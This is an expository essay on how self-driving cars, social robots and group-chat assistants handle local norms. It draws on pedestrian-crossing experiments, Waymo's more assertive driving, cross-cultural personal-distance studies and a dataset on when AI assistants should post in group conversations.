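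Researchers and carmakers have tried a wide range of designs, but companies have deployed far fewer, and regulators permit only a small set of signals. Waymo has tried out a display in its cars' roof domes, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show a car is driving itself. Most publicly documented automated vehicles in China seem to have no dedicated display. Common rules could eventually give the remaining signals the same meaning on every car, but a short list of simple lights is likely to favour signals broadcast to everyone over signals directed at one person. A 2020 survey by Dey and colleagues covered 70 display concepts, only nine of which let people tell with much precision whom a message was for.

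A light that only marks the car as automated has one advantage over the yielding signals in these experiments, which is that it is equally true for everyone who sees it and does not signal that anyone can cross. But pedestrians then have to judge from the car's movement whether it will let them cross, and how they interpret a slowing car depends partly on how drivers behave where they live.

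## Driving norms that differ from place to place

Traffic law leaves much of driving to custom. It can require a driver joining a motorway to give way, but it doesn't specify how small a gap she may enter or whether the driver behind should slow down to make room. Where there is no marked crossing, it often lets drivers choose whether to stop for someone waiting at the kerb. People settle these matters by habit, and the habits differ between countries and even between cities. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a shared pattern of such habits a driving culture and point out that it goes beyond the law and sometimes against it.

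Some driving habits are conventions. A flash of the headlights means "after you" in some places and "keep out of my way" in others, and either meaning works if everyone on the road shares it. Other habits, such as letting someone merge, are closer to social norms because the driver gives up a few seconds for another person's benefit. A self-driving car confuses people when it breaks a convention, but it may seem rude when it breaks a social norm, even if they expected it.

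### Crossing the road in four countries

In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) analysed a virtual reality experiment with 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Each participant crossed a two-lane street 60 times. The cars drove at 30 kilometres an hour, with random gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Some trials included a zebra crossing, the only place the cars stopped.

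| Measure | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, no zebra crossing | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Median wait, zebra crossing available | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Median gap accepted when crossing alone | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Middle half of those gaps | 4.5 to 7.5 s | 5.5 to 7.5 s |
| Median gap accepted when others crossed in a 4-second gap | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |

Without a zebra crossing, people in Japan waited about a third longer and let more gaps in traffic go by. Seeing others take a risk also influenced them less. But the typical gap people chose was the same in both countries, and choices within each country varied by several seconds. A car could therefore predict little about an individual pedestrian from the country alone.

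The researchers' prediction models support this. A neural network trained on the German crossings predicted the gaps pedestrians chose in Japan with an average error of 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.04 seconds for one trained on the Japanese crossings. When the researchers pooled the data, adding a country label didn't improve the predictions. Predictions of the routes people took across the road transferred less well. The German-trained network misplaced Japanese pedestrians by 0.95 metres on average, compared with 0.67 metres for the Japanese-trained one.

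Zhang and colleagues interpret the longer waits as caution and suggest that consideration for drivers may also play a part. Neither explanation shows what people expected the cars to do. Someone may stay on the kerb because she thinks no driver will stop for her, or because she dislikes taking even a small chance that one won't. A car must distinguish between these reasons to decide whether to yield.

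In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) studied crossings in front of an automated car. Fifteen people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney stood at a virtual crosswalk with a group of computer-controlled pedestrians. The car braked gently from a low speed, braked hard from a higher speed, or braked from the higher speed too weakly to stop before the crosswalk. The group stepped out before the car began to brake, stepped out near the end of its braking, or waited until it had stopped.

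At a 90% confidence level, the Spanish participants entered the road while the car was farther away in six of the nine combinations. The researchers count this as the riskier choice because they stepped out before the car had clearly shown it would stop. The Spanish participants also entered earlier when the group was daring, even if the car wasn't going to stop in time, while the Sydney participants did so only when the car braked gently.

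Martín Serrano and colleagues report how certain each difference is, but not its average size in metres. With 15 people in each country, a few bold individuals could account for much of a difference. The national labels are also doubtful, since 60% of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin. The researchers take the result as support for the view that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious than those of European origin. If they are right, some of the "Australian" caution came from habits that participants or their families brought from elsewhere.

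### Refitting a driving model to a new country

To make its cars drive like local drivers, a company could record traffic and train a new model for each country, but this takes a great deal of data. Lu and colleagues tried to separate what drivers everywhere have in common from what varies, so that only the differences need local data. They used recordings of motorway traffic in Germany, China and the United States, and tested their models over a total of 56,084 kilometres of driving.

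Their method works as follows:

1. It describes a car's situation by its speed, its acceleration and its time to collision with vehicles in eight directions. (Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed.)
2. For each action the car could take, a neural network produces 12 numbers that summarise the consequences, with later consequences counting for less. This is the general driving model.
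3. A list of 12 weights represents the driving culture. The method multiplies each of the network's numbers by its weight and adds up the results to get the value of the action.
4. The researchers set every weight to 1 and train the network on all the German data.
5. They then freeze the network and adjust only the weights, using a small sample of driving from the new country.

In symbols, with Ψ for the network's output in situation s and w for the weights:

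value of action a = w₁ × Ψ₁(s, a) + … + w₁₂ × Ψ₁₂(s, a)

A simplified version with only two numbers, one for progress and one for space, shows how new weights can change a decision. Suppose merging scores 0.8 for progress and 0.3 for space, while waiting scores 0.3 and 0.7. With both weights at 1, merging totals 1.1 and waiting totals 1.0, so the car merges. If drivers in the new country usually wait, refitting might lower the weight on progress to 0.8 and raise the weight on space to 1.2. Merging then totals 1.00 and waiting totals 1.08, so the car waits. The real network learns its 12 numbers from data, and they don't have such clear meanings.

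A small sample is enough to fit so few weights. Lu and colleagues used 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data. The table shows how far each model's times to collision differed from those of real drivers in 100 randomly chosen cases from the two countries.

| Model | Local data used | Error, China | Error, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, original weights | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
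| German model, refitted weights | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Model trained only on local data | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Model trained only on local data | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The first two rows give the fairer comparison because they differ only in the weights. The locally trained models use a different kind of network, so the amount of data may not be the only reason they did worse. Refitting didn't help on every measure. For acceleration in the United States, the German model had a slightly smaller error with its original weights than with the new ones (0.40 vs. 0.46 metres per second squared).

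The evidence that the weights capture culture is weaker. Most of the German cars were travelling at 15 to 45 metres per second, while speeds in the Chinese and American data were mostly below 25, and the Chinese dataset was built with traffic jams in mind. A German driver in a jam also drives slowly and close to the car in front, so some of the difference the method learned between Germany and China is probably due to how crowded the roads were. Comparing drivers in equally heavy traffic would help to separate the effects of culture and congestion.

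The recordings also come only from motorways, which have no pedestrians, cyclists or junctions, so they show few encounters in which people have to work out who will give way. Lu and colleagues leave more varied roads to future work.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model imitates local drivers. Nobody asked the people in the surrounding cars what they expected, and people may not want an automated car to drive as they do. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite survey evidence that most respondents would like automated cars to drive more conservatively than they do themselves.

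### "Confidently assertive" cars in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has changed how its cars drive in San Francisco, where they were already a familiar sight. For years they were extremely cautious. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a report for the *Wall Street Journal*, Bindley (2025) described cars that now changed lanes in a tunnel, pulled away the moment a light turned green and sometimes broke traffic rules.

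Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the service couldn't grow in such a busy city without the change. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, as Waymo's cars now do.

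Riders had reason to welcome this. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars, used to avoid taking them downtown after one got stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver or better, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars.

Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, had preferred the old style. He was using a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Bindley doesn't suggest that he was in danger, but he was "taken off guard" because he had learned to expect the car to wait longer. The early start saves the rider a second or two and spares the driver behind a wait.

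Another resident, Cossette Drossler, was in two minds. She didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that came to a complete stop on a quiet street with nobody around, and she makes rolling stops herself when she judges it safe. But she didn't entirely trust the car to make that judgment. (Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop fully.)

The authorities expected the cars to obey the law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of the city, pulled over a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but California law gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. According to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*, legislation due to take effect in July 2026 would hold operators liable for their cars' violations. The federal road safety regulator also began investigating Waymos that had allegedly driven past stopped school buses, and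 MotorBiscuit reports that schools in Austin counted 19 violations. It isn't clear that the new driving style caused them.

A reporter chose these people, so their views don't show how common each reaction was. But nearly all of them had encountered the cars in or around one city, and they still wanted different things from the cars. Waymo could not have decided whether to please Jeffries or Schreiber by copying "the San Francisco norm." The company's safety record doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over 100 million miles, but those miles span five cities and include some driven before the change.

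The change also created a problem that is rare with human drivers. Drivers' habits in a city usually shift slowly enough for people to keep up, but a software update can change a whole fleet's behavior at once, and the people who knew the cars best may be the most surprised.

### London and Tokyo

Waymo has since been preparing its cars for two cities where people drive on the left. Waymo (2025) announced in October that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Local professionals first drove the cars manually for tens of thousands of miles, which helped the company train its software in a simulated London. According to Waymo (2026), the cars began to drive themselves in April, with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

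In January, Waymo hoped to open to the public as early as September if the government changed the regulations in time, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve launched first. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes theirs as the city's first self-driving taxi service, but it isn't driverless. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human on board. Britain created a permit for driverless services in May, but it was still unused in early September.

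Driverless cars in London will have to adapt to more than driving on the left. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze full of buses, cyclists and "jaywalking" pedestrians. Jaywalking is an American notion. British law lets pedestrians cross most roads wherever they like, so a Londoner who steps out between two parked cars may be following both custom and the law.

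In Tokyo, Waymo works with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. Nihon Kotsu's drivers first drove the cars manually in seven central wards so that engineers could adapt the technology to local traffic patterns (The Robot Report). By March 2026 the cars were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). The three companies have since agreed to prepare a driverless commercial service for 2027 (Waymo, *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*). News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* gives the eventual fleet size as about 100 cars. At the end of October, Toyota said it would also start a driverless taxi service with Waymo in 2027, but the companies had not yet decided where (News On Japan, *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*).

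In both cities, Waymo began by having local professionals drive. This gives its engineers a record of how they drive there, but someone still has to decide which of their habits the cars should copy. A taxi driver's habits may also differ from those of other drivers and from what a visitor crossing the road expects.

### Locals and visitors at the same kerb

Suppose a car is approaching a spot with no marked crossing, where one pedestrian is waiting. If the car keeps going when she expected it to yield, she may step out and force it to brake hard. If it yields when she expected it to keep going, she hesitates, and the traffic behind has to wait for nothing. Let p be the share of pedestrians there who expect the car to yield, A the cost of the first error and B the cost of the second. If a correct guess costs nothing, the average costs are:

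keep going: p × A

yield: (1 − p) × B

Yielding is better when p is greater than B ÷ (A + B). The table uses invented costs, with B fixed at 1.

| Pedestrians who expect the car to yield | A | Cost of keeping going | Cost of yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Yield |
| 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Keep going |
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Yield |

The first two rows could describe two cities with different customs. The third could describe a faster road in the second city, where stepping out by mistake would be more dangerous. The car should yield on that road even though nine out of ten pedestrians don't expect it to.

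Visitors can have the same effect. On the second city's ordinary streets, A is 4 and yielding is better once p exceeds 20%. Suppose 5% of locals expect cars to yield, but 80% of visitors do, because drivers yield where those visitors live. If a tenth of the pedestrians are visitors, p is 12.5% and the car should keep going. Outside a railway station where three in ten are visitors, p is 27.5% and it should yield. A car that copied local drivers would make the wrong choice at the station, although most of the people there are locals.

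A real car can do better than act on an average by slowing down a little, early on, and watching whether the pedestrian steps forward or stays back. An external display might also help, though other people would see it. The pedestrian bears most of burden A, while the drivers and passengers bear most of burden B. Adding these burdens together is one of several possible ways to combine them.

The share p also depends on what cars do. If a large fleet always yields at such spots, more people will come to expect it, and some will step out in front of human drivers who don't yield. If the fleet never yields, pedestrians will learn to wait. A company can treat the local custom as given when it has a few cars, but not when it has thousands, because a fleet that size helps set the custom.

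### When custom breaks the law

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, about everyday driving decisions in which people's interests conflict. In the main example, an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty.

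Some of the experts distinguished between what the car would do and what it should do. Those who thought it would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic law and safety. Only one said it should stay behind, and that expert was the only specialist in the law of automated vehicles. Several said it should overtake, because a car following close behind can make a cyclist anxious, and a slow queue frustrates other drivers and may create new risks. The interviewers had asked for predictions, and only some of the experts volunteered a view about what the car should do, so these answers can't be counted as a vote.

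Some of the experts assumed that overtaking would be illegal, while another pointed out that in the UK a driver may pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour. A manoeuvre that is an ordinary courtesy in one country can therefore be an offence in another.

One interviewee thought that cars should adapt to local habits about who gives way. Another favoured the law in some situations and custom in others, saying that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it, but should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would add risk. The second interviewee's positions are consistent if safety comes first and the law second, which is roughly the order that Suryana and colleagues found across the interviews. By that order, driving around a stopped truck when the opposite lane is clear is easier to defend than making an illegal U-turn.

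This ordering is hard to apply because somebody has to judge what is safe, and Drossler's doubts about rolling stops concerned that judgment. A car that always obeys the law at least gives everyone who knows the law the same basis for predicting it. But people who learned to drive among rule-breakers may still misjudge it, for instance by following too closely as it approaches a stop sign.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That phrase is a normative expectation written into law, and applying it still requires some knowledge of what other people on the road expect. Stopping for someone at the kerb may be careful in a town where drivers usually do it, but may cause a rear-end collision where they don't.

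United Nations guidelines use a similar model of a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark for situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. Suryana and colleagues call these cases ethically straightforward because everybody benefits from avoiding a crash. The benchmark can show whether a car reacts to danger at least as well as a skilled driver would, but not how long that driver would stay behind the cyclist before crossing the double yellow lines.

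## Personal distance and manners toward robots across cultures

Drivers have a legal code, but no comparable code sets how close a robot may come to a stranger before it speaks, or whether it should bow, nod or offer a hand. People still have expectations about both, mostly normative ones. Researchers have long explained differences in these expectations by culture. That suggests a robot should follow the customs of its users' home country, but this works only if people from the same country want much the same thing.

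### How close is too close

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones. People keep roughly the first 46 centimetres for intimates, talk to friends at up to 122 centimetres, and deal with others more formally at up to 210. Hall also sorted cultures into "contact" cultures in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and "noncontact" cultures in North America, northern Europe and Asia.

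*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) checked this scheme against the answers of 8,943 people in 42 countries. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. They imagined being A and marked how close B could comfortably come during a conversation if B were a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them.

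The average distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, with the United Kingdom near the middle at about a metre (Jarrett, *You’re in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, 2017). The average in the United States was about 35 inches, or 89 centimetres (MinnPost, *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person*, 2017).

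Hall's map fits these results badly. Saudi Arabia should be a contact culture, but its participants wanted more space from strangers than those of any other country except Romania and Hungary. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, reanalysed 22 of the European samples and found that Portugal and Norway were among the countries where people wanted about a metre or more.

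The ranking also depends on who is approaching. Romanians kept strangers the farthest away but let close friends and relatives come nearer than most other nationalities did. A robot's designers would therefore have to decide whether it is more like a stranger or a close friend or relative, and the answer may change after it has worked in the same care home for a year.

A drawing is easy to use in 42 countries, but it records the distance people think they would want. Other researchers have a person, a robot or a figure on a screen approach until the participant tells it to stop. Scores on one such screen task correlate with the distances people keep in real life at up to 0.52 to 0.76, according to *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*. Even a correlation of 0.76 leaves more than 40% of the variation in real distances unexplained.

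### One country, many distances

For a robot, the spread within a country matters as much as the average. The largest national sample in the 42-country study came from Croatia, where 614 people gave an average distance of 109 centimetres for strangers, with a standard deviation of 29, according to *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them would fall between 80 and 138 centimetres, a range almost as wide as the gap between the Argentine and Romanian averages.

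Other populations may vary more or less than Croatians do. But suppose Argentines and Britons vary as much, and a robot meets one of each. The average Briton wants 20 centimetres more space than the average Argentine, yet the Argentine would want more space than the Briton about 31% of the time. If the Briton were replaced by a Romanian, the figure would be about 7%. Nationality helps predict who wants more space when two people come from opposite ends of the ranking, but most pairs of countries are much closer together than that.

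A person's sex and age hardly help predict how much distance they want. Sorokowska and her co-authors estimated that, with strangers, women wanted about 4 centimetres more distance than men, and age made no reliable difference. With acquaintances, a person 40 years older wanted about 3 centimetres more.

Some of the averages are also not very reliable. Romania's comes from 56 people, 48 of them women, and the researchers recruited participants through advertisements, through personal contacts and in shopping malls. They collected all the answers in 2013, before people learned to keep their distance during the pandemic.

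A more recent experiment compared individuals directly. In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) had 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki watch six figures, including a robot, walk towards them on a laptop screen. The students pressed a key to stop each figure when it came too close. On average, the Spanish students stopped the figures earliest and the Japanese students latest, the opposite of what Hall's scheme predicts.

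Based on the published rank statistics, a randomly chosen Spanish student would keep the figures farther away than a randomly chosen Japanese student about 74% of the time. Spanish students kept them farther away than Italian students in about 64% of such pairings, and Italian students farther than Japanese students in about 61%. If country made no difference, each percentage would be 50%. Iandolo and colleagues pooled the results for all six figures, so these percentages don't show how far away the students kept the robot in particular.

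### Robots approaching people

In *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People* (2014), Joosse, Poppe, Lohse and Evers surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina about how a robot should join a small group. Participants preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate zone, as a polite human would. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and the Argentine ratings were nearer to the American ones.

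Hall's scheme would have put the Argentines closest and the Chinese with the Americans. The results are also hard to predict from how close people let human strangers come, since Argentines accepted the shortest distances in the 42-country study. One possible reason is that people judge robots by different standards. Another is that no one in the survey was in the same room as the robot. Iandolo and colleagues suspect that norms of personal distance may not carry over directly from face-to-face meetings to screens.

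In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (2013), Eresha, Häring and colleagues asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to arrange two real Naos, humanoid robots 56 centimetres tall, as if the robots were chatting to each other. Both groups put them about 40 centimetres apart. Participants then arranged a three-way conversation that included themselves. Both groups left about 60 centimetres between the robots, but on average the Arab participants stood 66 centimetres from the robots and the Germans 86.

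The expected cultural difference therefore appeared only when the participants' own space was involved. The participants didn't seem to think robots should observe Arab or German manners with each other. The 20-centimetre gap was about as large as the standard deviation within the Arab group (20 cm) and smaller than that within the German group (26 cm).

In a second experiment, with mostly the same people, the robots walked up to each participant, stopping at 65 centimetres on some approaches and 85 on others, and participants said which distance they preferred. The Arab and German groups each split evenly between the two. If culture had determined the preference, the Arab participants would have chosen 65 and the Germans 85.

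Half of the participants hadn't noticed that the distances differed. The robots also distracted people by speaking gibberish and sometimes looking away at the wrong moment, and two Germans thought the robots were planning an attack. Eresha and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had noticed the difference. Of the 12 who also had a preference, nine chose the distance meant for their own culture. This is weak evidence because random choices would produce a result at least that strong about 7% of the time, and because the researchers picked this subgroup after seeing the disappointing overall result.

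Anxiety about robots was a better predictor than culture of how close people wanted a robot to be. People who preferred the closer robots scored 2.75 on a scale of negative attitudes towards robots, compared with 3.68 for those who preferred more distance. This difference held regardless of culture, and the two cultural groups had almost identical average scores.

Copying these distances to a different robot would be a mistake. People tend to want more space from taller and more human-like machines, as *SensHRPS* (2025) notes, and a Nao barely reaches an adult's knee or thigh. "Arab" is also a broad label. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about what robots should do and look like, and found differences both across cultures and between countries with similar cultural backgrounds.

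### Greeting people by nationality

Manners also include how bluntly a robot speaks. Eresha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot made recommendations to Chinese and German participants. The Chinese participants found it more likable and trustworthy when it gave its advice indirectly, while the Germans were less inclined to accept indirect advice. A robot advising both groups at once has to choose one style. A shared assistant writing one message in German to two colleagues must similarly choose between the familiar "ihr" and the formal "Sie".

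Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, present a prototype that chooses greetings by nationality. It is meant for places such as conferences, where visitors wear badges, and works as follows:

1. An ultrasonic sensor checks that the visitor is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away.
2. A camera reads the badge, and the robot looks up the nationality the visitor gave at registration.
3. A table supplies the greeting, such as a bow and "Konnichiwa" for Japan, a wai for Thailand or an offered handshake for Germany.
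4. If there is no match, the robot nods, says hello and keeps a conservative distance.
5. The robot estimates the visitor's mood from her face and shrinks the gesture to 65% of its full size if she looks stressed.

Hussain and colleagues apply the same distance limits to every nationality. They say the limits follow Hall's social zone, but that zone starts at 122 centimetres. Their half-metre limit is at the near edge of the distance people keep with friends.

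The design deliberately avoids guessing nationality from appearance. A robot that guessed might bow to a woman from Manchester whose parents came from Japan, and offer her colleagues a handshake. Even if she doesn't mind bowing, she may resent being treated as a foreigner in front of them. Reading a badge prevents this mistake, but the table still assigns the same greeting to everyone with the same passport, whatever they prefer. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a bow or a namaste from a machine that doesn't look human could come across as patronising, a risk they call "cultural parody".

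Treating everyone alike arguably isn't neutral either. A robot has to stop at some distance from a person and say something, and its designers are likely to pick what feels normal where they live, which leaves everyone else to adjust. That is a good reason to test a default on people from several countries and let users change it, but a much weaker reason to guess a person's preferences from their nationality, because such guesses perform poorly.

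It is less clear whether people welcome such treatment. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment with Egyptian and Japanese participants as evidence that culturally matched greetings improve acceptance and reduce discomfort. But people who enjoy a familiar greeting may still dislike a robot choosing it for them because of their culture. Eresha's participants rated whether the robots seemed friendly, cold or pushy, but did not rate whether they would mind a robot choosing its distance by their nationality. Hussain and colleagues haven't yet tested their robot on users.

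### Watching, asking or keeping back

A mixed group makes the problem harder because a robot's distances from two people can't differ by more than the distance between those people. Suppose one person is comfortable with a robot at 80 centimetres, another needs 140, and they are standing 50 centimetres apart. If the robot comes within 80 centimetres of the first, it is at most 130 from the second. It could stay 140 from both, but the first may then find it distant. Greetings are easier to adapt to each person because the robot can bow to one and nod to the next, although each will see how the other was greeted.

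One way to avoid relying on nationality is to approach slowly and watch how people react. The trouble is that by the time someone steps back, the robot has already come too close. Many people may not react visibly, if half of Eresha's participants didn't even notice a 20-centimetre difference. Those who do react may be responding to something else, such as an odd stare, or making room for a friend. Reading faces adds further errors, because the software can't reliably tell a distressed person from someone whose face looks tense at rest. Hussain and colleagues argue that it also requires people's explicit consent. (An assistant in a group chat can learn from a longer record of how its members behave.)

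Asking people how close a robot may come avoids most of these problems. At a conference, this requires only one more question on the registration form, which Hussain and colleagues propose adding. In a hotel lobby, a robot that asked every passer-by would be more annoying than one that stood slightly too close. People may also be reluctant to say in front of others that they want the robot farther away. Members of a group can give different answers, which reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

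A robot that keeps a fixed, cautious distance needs no information about the individual, but that distance has to be well above the average. Participants in the 42-country study gave the closest distance at which they were still comfortable, so a robot that stopped at the Croatian average of 109 centimetres would be too close for about half of Croatians. With four unrelated people all at that distance, the chance of suiting everyone would be about 6%. For a 90% chance, the robot would have to stop at about 165 centimetres. These figures assume that people want the same space from a robot as from a human stranger, which may be wrong for a small or alarming robot.

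A robot that stands that far away may seem cold, take up more of the floor or be hard to hear. Most people can easily correct this by stepping forward, and they may end up at the distance they would have chosen anyway. Eresha and colleagues describe an experiment in which people settled at the same distance whether they approached the robot or it approached them. But someone who is seated or hard of hearing would need the robot to offer to come closer.

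Neither team compared watching, asking and keeping back with one another. Still, the wide variation within countries favours starting with a cautious default and adjusting it to whoever is present. Hussain and colleagues suggest a similar approach for places without badges, where their robot would give a neutral greeting and then follow the visitor's lead. Where a robot sees the same people every day, as in a care home, the benefit of asking soon outweighs the interruption. The robot should still ask again from time to time, because when researchers repeated the on-screen distance task after 16 months, people's old and new scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.70.

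## When an assistant should speak in a group

An assistant in a group chat can intrude by posting at the wrong moment or in the wrong tone. One such assistant, Wabi, helps groups plan trips and keep shared calendars. It opened to everyone on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

With a single user, an assistant can treat the end of each message as its turn to reply. In a group, the current speaker may pick the next one, and otherwise anyone may start. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) takes these rules from the conversation analysts Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. If someone in a group of friends asks whether the museum opens on Mondays without naming anyone, the assistant is one of several members who could answer. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) adds that a text chat has no turn endings to detect, so the assistant has to decide at every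 moment whether to post.

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on this decision, frames it as one rule: the assistant should speak if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. Let p be the probability that the group needs the message, B the benefit if it does, and C the harm of the interruption if it doesn't. The assistant should then speak when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

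Each member has her own B and C. The friend who wants corrections might put B at 3 and C at 1, so for her the assistant should speak once it is 25% sure. The friend who dislikes them might put B at 1 and C at 4, so for her the threshold is 80%. If the assistant is 60% sure, it should speak according to the first friend's values but not the second's.

The assistant can reduce the downsides of speaking by changing how it speaks. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent that speaks only when a group misses or misstates a fact, and gives people a chance to fix the mistake first. In the museum case, it would wait to see whether another friend knew the opening hours. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites evidence that people respond better to private prompts from an agent than to public ones. People's preferences still differ under either approach. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes an assistant that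 offers suggestions to people talking face to face. Most participants valued the help, but they differed in how often they wanted it, and one worried when no suggestion came.

### Asking the people who were there

A transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent. To find out, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, built a dataset called PITCH from the judgments of people who had taken part in the conversations. They recruited 89 participants for 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Some groups discussed a research question, and others planned a trip or an event. Each session went as follows:

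1. The group chatted for 15 to 25 minutes without a script.
2. Members reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have posted, with search and AI drafting tools to help. This produced 384 messages.
3. Each member marked the best turn after which to post a message and the range of turns that would have been acceptable, or said that it should never appear. This produced 1,091 judgments.
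4. Members saw one another's choices and could revise their own.

Everyone chose the same best turn for only 30% of the messages. For half of the messages, the earliest and latest choices were more than two turns apart, and for a tenth they were at least 19 turns apart. Discussion didn't remove the disagreement, since people kept their original best turn in 85% of the judgments they revisited. Yet 77% of the messages (296 of 384) had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable.

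### Aiming for overlap

People who disagree about the best act may still agree on an acceptable one, so the assistant can choose from the acts they all accept instead of averaging their favourites.

In one of the conversations, members placed a suggestion about snacks at two points, one when food first came up and the other much later, when the subject returned. In an invented example, Ana thinks turn 8 is best and would accept turns 6 to 12, while Ben thinks turn 40 is best and would accept turns 11 to 42. The average of their best turns is 24, which is too late for Ana and may fall in the middle of a discussion about trains. Both would accept turn 11 or 12, although neither turn is anyone's favourite.

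The shared range runs from the latest opening to the earliest closing. Because each person's range is unbroken, a group lacks a shared turn only when at least two members' ranges don't overlap. An assistant that knew everyone's range could therefore tell exactly whose expectations conflicted. It could also satisfy everyone more often than by following one person, since some turn was acceptable to the whole group for 77% of messages, while a single member's best turn was acceptable to everyone else about 63% of the time.

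The same reasoning applies to other conflicts. People who want different amounts of space from a robot can usually all accept the largest distance, unless someone finds it cold. The two walkers who expect the robot to pass on opposite sides have no side they both accept. When no act is acceptable to everyone, an assistant could choose the one that the most people accept, as in approval voting.

The 77% figure probably overstates how often a real assistant could please everyone. Group members had written the messages to be helpful, and they judged that a message should never appear in only 44 of 1,091 cases. The friend who wants no unrequested messages would have rejected every one. The figure also includes revisions made after people saw one another's choices. Before those revisions, a member's best turn was acceptable to the whole group only 53% of the time.

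Members of larger groups should overlap less, because adding a person can shrink the shared range but never widen it. In the planning conversations, where the typical group had two members, 86% of messages had a shared turn. In the research discussions, where it had three, 71% did, though the subject matter may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues note that their groups were small, broadly egalitarian and largely from American research and social networks. A junior employee and her manager might overlap less, or she might be less willing to say that she disagrees.

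Allowing each person to mark only one unbroken range has the opposite effect, because someone who would have welcomed the snack suggestion at either point had to leave one out.

### Models speak too soon

Wang and her co-authors then gave the messages to 15 language models, in 28 configurations, and had each model choose when to post them. In the live version, a model saw one turn at a time and its first "yes" was final. In the easier versions, it could see five more turns or the whole conversation. People recruited online, who had not been in the conversations, also did the live version.

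| Who chose | Matched someone's best turn | Acceptable to someone | Acceptable to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

(The last column covers only the 296 messages that had a shared turn.)

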